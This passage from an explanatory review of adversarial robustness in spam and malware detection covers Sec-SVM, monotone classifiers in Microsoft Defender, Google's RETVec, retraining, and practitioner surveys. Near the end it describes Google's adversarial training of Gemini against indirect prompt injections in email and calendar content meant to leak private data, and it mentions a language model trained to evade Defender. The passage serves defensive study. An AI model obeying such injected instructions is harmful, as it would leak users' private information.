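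The limits keep the problem convex, because any weighted average of two weight vectors within the limits is also within them. The algorithm takes ordinary gradient steps and, after each one, moves any weight outside its permitted range back to the nearest limit. It needs no inner maximisation, although Demontis and colleagues simulated attacks when choosing the limits.

They tested the method on 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps. They kept the 10,000 features that best distinguished harmless from malicious apps, out of more than a million that DREBIN extracts from this dataset. In each of ten runs, they trained the detectors on 30,000 apps, set aside another 30,000 for simulated attackers who had to build their own copy of the detector, and tested on the rest.

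Without an attack, Sec-SVM caught slightly less malware than the ordinary SVM at a false positive rate of 1%. In a simulated attack, the attacker knew all the weights and could add any feature but remove only those that come from the app's code. The ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two features were changed, and Sec-SVM's after fifteen. The paper calls this an improvement of about ten times, but these figures give 7.5.

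The attack changed lists of features instead of real apps. Pierazzi and colleagues later edited real apps, and every app that their tool managed to edit evaded Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues found that an attacker who makes enough changes can give malware almost the same features as harmless apps, and no choice of weights can then separate the two.

Sec-SVM also loses sparsity, meaning that few of its weights are zero. A sparse detector uses less memory and time, and a few features are enough to explain its warnings. Sec-SVM instead bases each decision on thousands of features with similar weights. This is a drawback for DREBIN, whose designers meant it to run on a phone and explain its warnings.

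A companion study looked for a compromise. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, combined two regularisers:

$$(1-\rho)\sum_j|w_j|+\rho\,\max_j|w_j|$$

The sum pushes weights to zero, and the maximum evens out the large ones. Raising $\rho$ makes the classifier more secure but less sparse. This regulariser, called the octagonal regulariser, was compared with four others on spam described by 200 words and on PDF files described by counts of 114 keywords. Each training set had only 500 examples.

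The infinity-norm SVM, which penalises only the largest weight, resisted the attacks best on both tasks, as the pairing of norms predicts. The octagonal version was reasonably secure with far fewer nonzero weights. On PDF files it was more secure than the ordinary SVM, although its weights were less even. The attacker there could add keywords but not remove them, since removing one can break the file. It could therefore exploit only the features that make a file look harmless, so the evenness of the other weights didn't matter.

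### Models that added content cannot fool

If an attacker can only add content, a linear detector can stop the attack completely by having no negative weights. In Sec-SVM this would mean setting every lower limit to zero. More generally, a classifier $f$ is monotone if raising any feature never lowers its malware score:

$$x\le x'\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)\le f(x')$$

Monotone training is robust optimisation with a trivial inner maximisation. Adding content to a malicious file cannot increase the model's loss on it, so the worst-case loss over all possible additions is the file's ordinary loss.

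Against an attacker who can add anything, restricting the search to monotone classifiers also sacrifices nothing. Take any classifier $f$ and replace its score for each file with the lowest score that additions could produce:

$$g(x)=\min_{\delta\ge 0} f(x+\delta)$$

The new classifier is monotone, because a file that already has more content leaves the attacker fewer options. It does as well as $f$ on attacked malware and never gives a harmless file a higher score than $f$ does. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves more generally that, after suitable processing of the features, every classifier robust under a given threat model can be written as a monotone one. The paper also proposes ERDALT, a framework that learns this processing together with the classifier.

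*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on Windows programs. It first reviewed 13 categories of features and dropped five, mostly because attackers could easily change them in both directions. One of these was the internet addresses a program contacts.

They rewrote other features so that attackers could easily raise their values but not lower them. An attacker can remove a digital signature but can hardly obtain one from a company like Microsoft, so the signature feature is 1 for a program without a trusted signature and 0 for a program with one. Malware that must open 40 files to work can open more but not fewer, so they used features such as "opened at least 32 files".

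Training needed no special software because XGBoost, a common library for boosted trees, supports monotone constraints. The data covered 1.1 million programs that the scanning service VirusTotal examined between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, the researchers trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000.

The monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware on average at a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector caught 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues describe the difference of about 13 percentage points as the cost of security. The ordinary detector also had the features they had removed from the monotone one, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from the monotonicity constraint.

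Running both detectors and flagging a program if either flagged it recovered most of the loss. In one setting, the monotone detector caught 55.9% of malware, the ordinary one 69.4%, and the pair 72.9%, with a combined false positive rate of 1.1%. An attacker who adds content can defeat the ordinary detector, but the monotone one still catches 55.9%.

This guarantee holds only for the changes that the researchers judged easy. They expected that rewriting a program to avoid a suspicious library function would be harder for a malware author, but not impossible.

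Other researchers have applied the idea to logs of what programs do as they run. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, each new log line can only raise a program's malware score, so a detector can stop the program as soon as the score is high enough, without waiting to see whether later activity looks innocent. *More Is Never Less* (2026) uses monotone multiple-instance learning, which classifies an object from its parts, as a practical defence against added content.

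### Monotone models in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft deployed its first monotone models in late 2018, in the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus product, and credited the work by Incer and colleagues. The models use logistic regression, a linear method, and ignore every feature that suggests a file is harmless. By 2019, Microsoft was using three such classifiers and described them as standard components of the product.

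Microsoft's main example is signed malware. Criminals have impersonated real businesses to get trusted certificates, and the ransomware LockerGoga carried a valid signature. An ordinary model may give a signed file a lower malware score, but the monotone models don't use the signature. They also resist an attack that researchers had recently demonstrated, which hid known malware by appending text from a computer game.

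As in the academic study, the monotone models catch less malware overall than ordinary models, so Microsoft runs both kinds and combines the results. One monotone model protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model caught. This is good evidence that monotone models are useful in practice, although Microsoft's account does not include a false positive rate.

This should count as adoption of robust learning, because Microsoft chose the constraint to stop a particular attack and used it to train models in a product that protects customers. Microsoft did not have to generate working attacks or choose how many features an attacker might change, so it avoided most of the obstacles to adversarial training on malware.

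### Google's text representation for spam

Spammers often disguise words by misspelling them, inserting invisible characters, or swapping letters for identical-looking ones from another alphabet. Many text classifiers split text into tokens, and a disguised word can produce quite different tokens from the original. RETVec, a system that Google developed for Gmail and other products, is designed to give both versions nearly the same numerical representation.

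Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, describe how it works:

1. It takes up to 16 characters of each word and writes each character's standard computer code as 24 binary digits, which gives 384 numbers per word.
2. A small neural network with 230,000 parameters turns these into 256 numbers.
3. During training, the network learns to give two versions of the same word similar descriptions and different words dissimilar ones.

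The training data contained words from 157 languages, and 80% of the examples had random errors, such as deleted, inserted, substituted or swapped characters.

According to Google's *Improving text classification* (2023), switching the Gmail spam classifier to RETVec improved spam detection by 38%, lowered the false positive rate by 19.4% and reduced the classifier's use of Google's AI chips by 83%. The improvement in detection is small in absolute terms. In a test on Google's internal data, Bursztein and colleagues found that RETVec raised the share of spam caught by about 0.51 percentage points at a false positive rate of 0.80%. This was 38% of the spam that the old model had missed, so the old model must have missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%.

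The 38% in Google's announcement probably also refers to missed spam. If detection itself had risen by 38%, the old filter could have caught no more than 73% of spam.

RETVec is only partly a form of robust learning. Its designers had attackers in mind, but they trained it on random errors rather than searching for the most damaging ones. The training may matter less than the way RETVec encodes characters. Bursztein and colleagues ran three kinds of character attack on a small model that sorts news articles by topic. The attacks succeeded 71.3% of the time with SentencePiece, the common method that Google replaced in its internal test, and 44.8% with RETVec. The attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time when the model used only RETVec's binary digits, without the trained network.

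An attack that succeeds 44.8% of the time is still a serious problem, and better handling of misspellings does little against a spammer who rewords the message. But RETVec caught more spam with fewer false alarms and less computing, so Google had no trade-off to weigh. Adversarial training usually makes at least one of these worse.

### Retraining on new attacks

Regular retraining is an alternative to robust learning, and it can help more than any method above. Incer and colleagues trained an ordinary detector on scans from before March 2013, tested it on later malware, and compared it with detectors retrained just before each test. The figures in brackets are false positive rates.

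| Start of test | Trained in March 2013 | Retrained just before the test |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 68.1% (0.9%) | 68.1% (0.9%) |
| July 2013 | 71.1% (1.7%) | 85.0% (0.8%) |
| November 2013 | 67.5% (5.7%) | 73.7% (0.9%) |
| February 2014 | 58.0% (9.6%) | 69.3% (1.1%) |
| June 2014 | 46.6% (3.8%) | 76.9% (0.9%) |

After 15 months, the old detector caught 30 percentage points less malware than the retrained one and raised about four times as many false alarms. The monotone detector also got worse, with its detection rate falling from 57.1% to 44.3% and its false positive rate rising from 1.0% to 4.6%. A company that uses monotone models must therefore still retrain them, because malware and ordinary software both change for many reasons besides evasion.

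A company that retrains often already has the labelled data and computers it needs, so each update costs little extra. Retraining also makes an attacker's knowledge of the model outdated, which is why Demontis and colleagues recommend using it alongside Sec-SVM.

Training on collected attacks also avoids the increase in false positives that training on generated attacks can cause. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that, in earlier work, retraining malware classifiers on generated attacks drastically increased false positives. The paper's own method is meant to avoid this by accounting only for small changes to the structure of a PDF file.

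Retraining fails unless somebody first notices the attack and labels it correctly. Users report spam that reaches their inboxes, but they may never notice malware that steals data quietly. Incer and colleagues labeled a program malicious in their study if at least four antivirus products flagged it. Malware that evaded nearly all the products would have entered the training data as harmless.

### Layers of detection and human reviewers

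An attacker who evades one model may still have to get past several other defences. *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free*, a Google presentation, lists traditional antivirus programs, sandboxes and a newer AI document scanner among the defences for attachments. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how Defender runs suspicious files in a sandbox and gives its models a record of each file's behaviour, such as which other files it changed. Adding harmless-looking text to a file doesn't change what it does when it runs. *Detonating a bad rabbit* reports protection against the Bad Rabbit ransomware within 14 minutes.

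Microsoft also keeps some models in the cloud instead of on customers' computers. Malware authors used to test new versions privately against a copy of the antivirus program until one got through. To test against a cloud model, they have to send it their files, which lets Microsoft observe the attempts and respond. Attackers therefore lose the unlimited private testing that most of the strongest attacks in the research literature require. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes a campaign that tried to infect more than 1,000 people in 30 minutes, and credits models on the computers and in the cloud with blocking it.

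Layered detectors help less if they miss the same files. Incer and colleagues tested two detectors together that would have caught about 86% of malware if their mistakes had been unrelated. The pair caught 72.9%, only 3.5 percentage points more than the ordinary detector alone. The second detector was still worth having because attackers must change a file in a different way to evade it.

Determined attackers can sometimes get through all the layers. Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (2025) reports that a language model trained to evade Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's security product for organisations, produced malware that completely bypassed it about 8% of the time.

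Human reviewers can help with files that are hard for a model to classify. Incer and colleagues cite a study in which a detector caught 72% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Sending a small number of files to an analyst raised the detection rate to 89%. An analyst can consider information missing from the model's features, so a change designed to evade the model may not fool the analyst. But analysts can check only a small share of the files, and malware that the model confidently classifies as harmless may never reach them.

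### When reacting is better value than planning ahead

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) gives a theoretical argument for learning from attacks as they happen. It models a company that divides a fixed security budget among the routes an attacker could take through its systems. Spending more on a route makes it more expensive to attack. In each round, the company sets its spending, the attacker sees this and chooses an attack, and the company learns which route the attacker used.

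The company starts with no knowledge of the routes or of what the attacker wants. After each attack, it multiplies the spending on the attacked route by some factor and rescales all spending to fit the budget. This moves money gradually towards the routes that are actually attacked, rather than moving the whole budget to the latest one. Suppose two equally exposed routes each get half the budget, and the factor is 1.25. One attack on the first route raises its share to about 56%, and a second raises it to 61%.

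They compare this with the best fixed plan, which a company could choose only if it knew everything in advance. If $B$ is the budget, $E$ the set of routes, $T$ the number of attacks and $\overline{w^{-1}}$ the average of how much each unit of spending raises the attacker's cost on a route, the attacker's average extra profit against the reactive company is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\log|E|}{2T}}+\frac{B\,(\log|E|+\overline{w^{-1}})}{T}$$

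With 100 routes and $\overline{w^{-1}}=1$, this limit is about 1.6% of the budget after 10,000 attacks. After only ten attacks, it exceeds the whole budget, so the guarantee is useless.

Planning ahead can do much worse than reacting to attacks if the plan is based on a wrong idea of the attacker. Suppose a company has ten equally exposed targets, and only one contains anything the attacker wants. If the company doesn't know which one, it will spend a tenth of its budget on each. The attacker then gets ten times the return on each unit they spend, compared with what they would get if the whole budget protected the valuable target. A reactive company learns from the attacks which target matters. Prediction games carry a similar risk if they make wrong assumptions about the attacker.

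The result concerns security budgets, so it doesn't prove that retraining a spam filter works as well as solving a prediction game. But its two main conditions help show where retraining makes sense. The company must be able to move its spending freely, and no single attack can be catastrophic. A mail provider nearly meets both. It can update its filter every day, it receives enough spam to learn quickly, and one more spam message in an inbox does little harm.

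Ransomware is a harder case, because the first successful attack may shut down a whole organisation. Barth and colleagues accept that reacting is a poor defence against catastrophic attacks, since the defender gets no next round to apply what it has learned. An antivirus company can still learn from an attack on one customer in time to protect the others, but this does not help the first victim, or anyone at all if the attacker writes new malware for each target.

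## What do practitioners say stops them?

In interviews and surveys, most people who build machine-learning systems say that they have never heard of attacks on these systems, that nobody has asked them to defend against such attacks, or that they doubt anyone would attack their model. These obstacles arise before the computing time, lost accuracy and engineering work that robust methods involve, which some practitioners do complain about. Few of those questioned build spam filters or malware detectors, so their answers explain low adoption across industry better than low adoption at security companies.

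The most detailed account comes from Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, for 80 minutes on average. The job advert didn't mention security, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. The interviewers asked about each person's training, current project and general security practices before raising attacks on models. Nearly half the participants did not know about such attacks, and only one had implemented a defence.

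Mink and colleagues sort the barriers into three groups. Practitioners have little motivation to learn about attacks and little training in them, they cannot assess the risk to their own systems, and their organisations' structure and goals favour other work.

### Little reason to learn about attacks

The participants mostly learned what their projects, employers and degrees required, which almost never included attacks on models. Only one, a defence contractor, recalled a project that explicitly considered such attacks. Company security courses covered passwords and phishing. Three participants had encountered the subject at university, but none could describe a specific defence. Research papers were the main detailed source, but participants found them hard to read and even harder to apply. Several regarded machine learning and security as unrelated fields.

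Larger organisations were not much better informed. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations, of which 18 had more than 1,000 employees and ten worked in cybersecurity. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of machine-learning models and the person responsible for security. The earlier figure of six organisations ready to assign staff comes from these interviews. Only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on models. One security analyst said the subject "looks futuristic" next to phishing and ordinary malware.

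Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they were not securing their machine-learning systems and three said they were. The three that gave no usable answer were government bodies, so all ten cybersecurity organisations must have given one, and at least seven of them were not securing their models. The paper's introduction gives a slightly different figure, 25 of 28 without the right tools, which leads to the same conclusion.

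Some of these organisations could hardly have adopted adversarial training by themselves. Ten relied on machine learning as a service, in which a cloud provider supplies the models or the training software, and one respondent expected the provider to handle robustness. Many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in popular software libraries had already been tested against attacks, which gave them no reason to ask for robust versions.

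In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees to find out how practitioners picture attacks. They asked participants to draw their machine-learning workflow and point out possible threats. Participants often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems, and some began a sentence about evasion and ended it talking about cryptographic keys. Anyone who thinks that encryption or access controls prevent evasion will not look for a robust training method.

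The participants also thought about whole workflows with several components, while most research studies one model in isolation. To them, making one model more robust may look like a small improvement. Of the 14 who listed their company's goals for its models, 13 named performance and six named security.

### Judging whether evasion is a risk

A company that knows about evasion still has to decide whether anyone would attempt it. Hardly any of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed tested their models against attacks before release, and none monitored them for attacks afterwards. They measured accuracy and tried odd inputs, such as very large or negative numbers. An attacker can search for evasive inputs just by sending queries, but one interviewee, whose company let outsiders query its models over the internet, believed that an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal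 systems.

For a larger sample, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people, whom they found mainly through online communities and direct messages. The anonymous questionnaire described several attacks without naming them and asked how relevant each one was and why. The most common reasons for dismissing evasion were these:

| Reason | Number of replies |
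|---|---|
| An attacker could not reach the data | 11 |
| The attack did not apply to this use of the model | 10 |
| Nobody would have a motive | 7 |
| A defence was already in place | 4 |
| The attack would be hard to carry out | 3 |

Some of these answers are probably correct. A hospital that trains a model on its own scans and accepts no images from outsiders faces little risk of evasion. But a mail provider could not give the first answer, because anyone can send an email.

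The respondents' own experience gave them little reason to worry about attacks on machine learning. Twenty-four said that somebody had circumvented one of their AI systems, but only five of them described an attack on machine learning. Three of the five described evasion, though two of those three were writing about self-driving cars and doubted that it was deliberate. Other replies concerned data breaches, botnets and stolen computing power. Half of all respondents thought an attack in the next 12 months unlikely, and 17% thought it likely.

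The 15 respondents from IT security companies rated evasion as significantly more relevant than the others did. Organisations had more security measures in place if they had suffered attacks, expected more attacks or had used machine learning for longer. Company size made no difference. Since large companies can afford more measures, this is evidence against money as the main obstacle, but it is weak because the questionnaire listed general measures such as documentation, human review and incident response, and did not mention robust training.

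### How often do people name cost or accuracy?

The third group of barriers in the interviews by Mink and colleagues comes closest to the technical explanations, but much of it concerns how companies organise work. Machine-learning teams had little contact with security teams, and usually nobody was responsible for protecting the models. Several participants said they would leave this to others, such as security staff, web developers or the company's owner.

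Several participants said they lacked the time to understand the defences and build them. Several also named money, by which they meant the cost of staff. One estimated that a company would need three or four specialists and that all the resources would cost millions of dollars a year. No participant quoted in the study mentioned the computing needed for training. When participants mentioned complexity, they meant the difficulty of understanding papers and reproducing their results, which arises long before a team has to generate working malware or choose an uncertainty set.

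Lost accuracy is the one technical drawback that several participants raised directly. One said that a bank would refuse any loss of accuracy because errors lose it money. Another thought customers would accept a loss if the project would otherwise collapse. Both answers fit the break-even condition for robust models, under which the loss is worthwhile only if attacks are frequent or harmful enough. Mink and colleagues chose not to measure how common each view was, so we cannot tell from their interviews whether time, money or accuracy matters most.

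Participants also wanted defences built into the libraries and cloud platforms they already used. None knew of any existing toolkit, although IBM's toolbox for adversarial training had been available since 2018. Part of the shortage they described was therefore a lack of awareness. Better publicity could solve that for someone who classifies images, but a company that detects malware would still have to write realistic attacks itself.

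Respondents in the newest survey also named accuracy most often. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Kakkad, Chung and colleagues asked 12 professionals how security practices would affect a machine-learning project. About eight expected the main effect to be on accuracy, two on time and two on overall performance. The question covered security practices in general, and the answers were expectations, not measurements. The researchers recruited some of the respondents at a 2023 conference, so the survey may not reflect opinion in 2026.

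*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) calls for more research on defences and considers the objection that many already exist but are hard to integrate, lower performance, add delay or require changes to a company's hardware and procedures. It offers no survey to support this objection. It also notes that industry may have useful defences that never appear in papers. Surveys could easily miss these too, since respondents may not be free to describe them.

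### Who the studies leave out

Practitioners can report the computing required for adversarial training as an obstacle only if they have heard of the attacks, decided that they matter, found the method and estimated what it would take. Most respondents had stopped long before that point. In the interviews by Mink and colleagues, one person in 21 could have compared a defence's costs with its benefits from experience. The fact that the others didn't mention computing is therefore no evidence that they have enough of it. If every company learned about evasion tomorrow, many might then find that computing is an obstacle.

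The samples also include few people who build security products. Most of the 21 interviewees worked on tasks such as forecasting sales or estimating property prices, and none is listed as building a detector for spam, malware or fraud. In the survey of 139, about one respondent in nine worked in IT security. Siva Kumar and colleagues included the most cybersecurity organisations but did not report those organisations' answers separately, and such organisations do not necessarily build detectors.

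People who volunteer for these studies probably know more about the subject than their colleagues do. Nine people looked at the questionnaire from Grosse and colleagues but declined to fill it in because they felt they knew too little about the topic, had never come across it or thought it irrelevant to their field. After internal risk assessments, two multinational companies refused to let Bieringer and colleagues interview their staff. Awareness in industry may therefore be even lower than the surveys found, and the views of some of the largest companies are missing.

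Researchers at Google, Microsoft and Avast have published work on attacks and defences, so lack of knowledge cannot explain these companies' choices. The measured drawbacks of robust training and the behaviour of real attackers are better evidence of such companies' reasons than a survey of data scientists in other industries.

### Do real systems face the attackers in research papers?

Adversarial training usually prepares a model for a white-box attacker. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) tested how often such an attacker could exist. They surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023, asking who could see or change the training data, inputs, outputs and model. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both access the model and submit inputs, while black-box evasion was possible for 34.6%.

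A black-box attacker who works by trial and error also needs enough queries. The next table compares how many queries practitioners said outsiders could make with the smallest number that 11 published attacks needed.

| Queries | Practitioners who allowed this many | Published attacks that needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% | 1 |
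| More than 100,000 | 1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 16% | – |
| No answer | 19% | – |

Most of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. About 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000, which would have been enough for these attacks. Even with enough queries, an attack can fail. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks on commercial image-recognition services and found them less effective than research papers had reported. Those papers had claimed success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries.

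Adversarial training can still help despite this mismatch, because a model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a less informed one who can make the same changes. But a company may give up accuracy to stop an attacker who has no way of getting the model's parameters.

The 4.1% figure also understates the danger, because an attacker can train a substitute model, compute gradients on it, and try the resulting inputs on the real system. Grosse and colleagues warn that their survey covers only access that practitioners know about. Security products are probably more exposed than the average system because they exist to examine material from strangers.

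In the same survey, about 36% of respondents needed answers in real time, and only 11% said that speed did not matter. Randomised smoothing, a method for certifying robustness, would be difficult to fit into many of the respondents' systems because it runs the model many times for each input.

### How real attackers behave

Practitioners at a 2022 research seminar in Germany said they weren't interested in the research because "Real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), a team from Meta, Norton and several universities, examined this claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that they could trace to gradient-based attacks.

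They then examined a security company's phishing detector. NIST cites this study for its cropped, masked and blurred images. They counted about 9,000 samples in July 2022 that the detector was uncertain about, although NIST gives a figure of 4,600. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at only a small subset of the rest, so the 100 evasive pages they collected are good evidence of how attackers evade the detector, but not of how often they try.

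One account of spam detection at Facebook helps explain why gradients may be of little use to attackers. The system has several layers, each of which mixes machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that involve large numbers of attempts, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The final decision combines several layers and is delayed, so spammers don't get the prompt verdict on each attempt that they would need to estimate a gradient by trial and error.

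In a 2021 contest that gave attackers better conditions, people still did well without mathematical optimisation. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could query but not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-place team 608, and Apruzzese and colleagues report that both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Spammers appear to work in a similar way. One respondent to the survey of 139 had seen users try different comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse models, then share what they found.

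Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers choose the method that works with the least money and effort, and that companies will not build a defence against an attack they consider unlikely. Researchers had seldom considered what either side spends. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

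*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this argument to network intrusion detection. It argues that most defences against gradient attacks are expensive and bring little benefit there, because outsiders can neither see the model nor query it. It adds no new observations of how real attackers behave, relying instead on the earlier work by Apruzzese and others.

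Mink and colleagues say that known cases may understate the true number of attacks on machine-learning systems because such attacks are hard to detect, and none of their participants was looking for them. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) also says that these attacks are much more common than many practitioners realise. The phishing study would miss well-made gradient attacks, because it examined pages the detector was uncertain about, and such an attack would leave the detector confident that the page was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot yet prove their claim.

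Still, the documented attacks do little to support the opposite view. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* reviews supposedly real cases, mainly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some, academics attacked a real product without malice, and in others the attack would not have achieved anything a criminal wanted. Mink and colleagues do cite real crimes, in which attackers fooled the face recognition of the Chinese payments company Ant Group to impersonate its customers, but they do not say that the attackers used gradients.

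Gradient attacks on deployed detectors are probably rare, at least while simpler tricks work. This is a reason not to train on gradient attacks by default, but defenders still have reason to plan for attackers in general. A phishing detector could be trained on cropped and blurred logos, and Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge. Attackers may also change their methods once simple tricks fail or better ones take less effort. The language model trained to evade Microsoft Defender, for instance, did work that would once have required a skilled person.

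### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance puts little pressure on companies to use robust training. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks and defences is voluntary. It rates adversarial training highly, but its warnings about the method would give a cautious manager reasons to delay adopting it.

The European Union's AI Act makes security a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk, which do not include ordinary spam filters. Article 15 names both poisoning and evasion but requires measures against them only "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider this qualification crucial because many systems give attackers no opportunity to carry out a particular attack. A company could meet such a requirement with access controls or monitoring instead of a robust model.

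Mink and colleagues want more companies to defend their models, but they recommend starting with lightweight monitoring rather than robust training, because monitoring hardly affects a model's accuracy and would show a company whether anyone is attacking it. They also found that outside requirements can change what practitioners learn. One participant had taken security courses only because large clients expected the certificates, but the researchers knew of no certificate that covered attacks on machine learning.

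## Where have these methods been deployed?

Apart from Microsoft's monotone classifiers and, in part, Google's RETVec, the clearest deployments are outside spam, malware and fraud detection. Security agencies have used game theory to schedule patrols since 2007. More recently, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have described training their language models on automatically generated attacks.

### Patrols at airports and ports

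In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide when to set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals to patrol with dogs. Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California had built the program around a Stackelberg game. The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on passenger flights, adopted a related program called IRIS in 2009. The US Coast Guard first used another program, PROTECT, for patrols in the port of Boston in 2011.

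These agencies have too few officers to guard everything, and an attacker can watch for weeks to learn their habits. A random schedule prevents the attacker from knowing where the officers will be on a given day, but it should still favour the more important targets.

In the game, the defender moves first and chooses a probability $c_t$ of guarding each target $t$. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching, then attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. Each target needs four numbers, which are the payoffs to the defender and to the attacker if the target is guarded (+) and if it is not (−). If the attacker chooses target $t$, the expected payoffs are

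$$U_D(t)=c_t\,U_D^{+}(t)+(1-c_t)\,U_D^{-}(t),\qquad U_A(t)=c_t\,U_A^{+}(t)+(1-c_t)\,U_A^{-}(t)$$

Suppose an airport has two terminals, A and B, and one dog team to guard them. If an attacker strikes an unguarded terminal, the attacker gains 10 at A or 5 at B, and the airport loses 4 at A or 10 at B. An attack on a guarded terminal fails, and neither side gains or loses anything. If the team guards A with probability $c$ and B the rest of the time, the attacker's expected gain is $10(1-c)$ at A and $5c$ at B, so A is the better target when $c$ is below 2/3.

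The solver checks each target in turn. The attacker chooses A only if $c$ is at most 2/3, so the airport's expected loss of $4(1-c)$ is at least 1.33. The attacker chooses B only if $c$ is at least 2/3, so the loss of $10c$ is at least 6.67. The airport therefore sets $c$ at 2/3, or just below it so that the attacker strictly prefers A. Guarding both terminals equally would also lead the attacker to choose A, but with an expected loss of 2.

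For a larger airport, the solver does the same with one linear program per target and keeps the best result. The airport had eight terminals, so the attacker in a game about dog patrols has only eight possible responses. This avoids the main difficulty of Stackelberg prediction games, where the attacker has far too many responses to check one by one.

Uncertainty about the attacker makes the game harder to solve. With five possible types of attacker, each choosing among eight terminals, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations of responses. ARMOR's solver, DOBSS, avoids listing them by putting all the types into one mixed-integer program, in which yes-or-no variables mark the terminal each type chooses. For air marshals, the difficulty is the number of possible schedules, since ten teams can be assigned to 100 flights in about 17 trillion ways. The solvers for that game work mainly with the probability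 of guarding each flight and construct complete schedules only as needed.

### Where the payoffs came from

Experts supplied the payoffs. At the airport, the researchers worked them out with security officers, who knew how the terminals differed in size, passenger numbers and types of flight. For IRIS, 2,500 flights with four payoffs each would need 10,000 numbers, so the system calculated the payoffs from officials' ratings of a much smaller number of attributes. The Coast Guard could draw on its existing risk assessments for ports.

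PROTECT also dropped the assumption that the attacker always finds the best target. It used a model called quantal response, in which the attacker chooses target $t$ with probability

$$q_t=\frac{e^{\lambda U_A(t)}}{\sum_s e^{\lambda U_A(s)}}$$

When $\lambda$ is 0, the attacker chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows, the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best target. In the two-terminal example, both terminals are equally attractive at $c=2/3$, so this attacker would choose each half the time and the airport's expected loss would rise from 1.33 to 4. With equal guarding and $\lambda=1$, the attacker would choose A about 92% of the time, for a loss of about 2.2. The schedule that is best against a perfectly rational attacker therefore does worse than equal guarding against this one.

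Terrorist attacks are too rare for anyone to test these programs by counting the attacks they prevented. Instead, the researchers compared the new schedules with uniformly random ones and with earlier human schedules, using the same kind of model that had produced the new schedules. They also asked security staff to judge them. In Boston, the Coast Guard compared patrols before and after the change and had a team assess them from an attacker's point of view. This evidence is weaker than that of Brückner and colleagues, who tested their spam filters on mail from real spammers.

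The agencies adopted the programs anyway, probably because the alternative was to write schedules by hand, and people are bad at making them unpredictable. A poor schedule also does limited harm. Sending dogs to the wrong terminal wastes a few hours of their time, whereas a poor malware detector can block thousands of customers' files.

The small size of the game also helped. A game with eight terminals needs 32 payoffs, which officers can discuss one at a time. An attacker who may change any 10 of a malware detector's 10,000 yes-or-no features has about $3\times10^{33}$ options, and nobody can say what each is worth. The patrol programs do not learn from labelled examples, so their success does not show that prediction games would work in a spam filter.

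### Google's training of Gemini

Adversarial training has reached products with many users through language models, where developers use it to defend against prompt injection. These attacks can work because current models do not reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the material they process.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist them:

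1. They created a varied set of conversations in which the model uses tools such as email and calendars and has access to invented private information.
2. Automated attackers searched for injections that made the model leak this information. The successful ones served as seeds for many thousands more.
3. The researchers generated a correct response to each successful attack by running the model with an added warning. They kept only responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the injection.

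They then trained Gemini on these examples to give the correct responses. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and doesn't need a sample answer for it to copy.

In the tests, three automated attackers that could adapt to the model tried to make it reveal a passport number through an email or a calendar event. Only the email tool had appeared in the training data. The table gives the share of each attacker's attempts that succeeded.

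| Tool | Attacker | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
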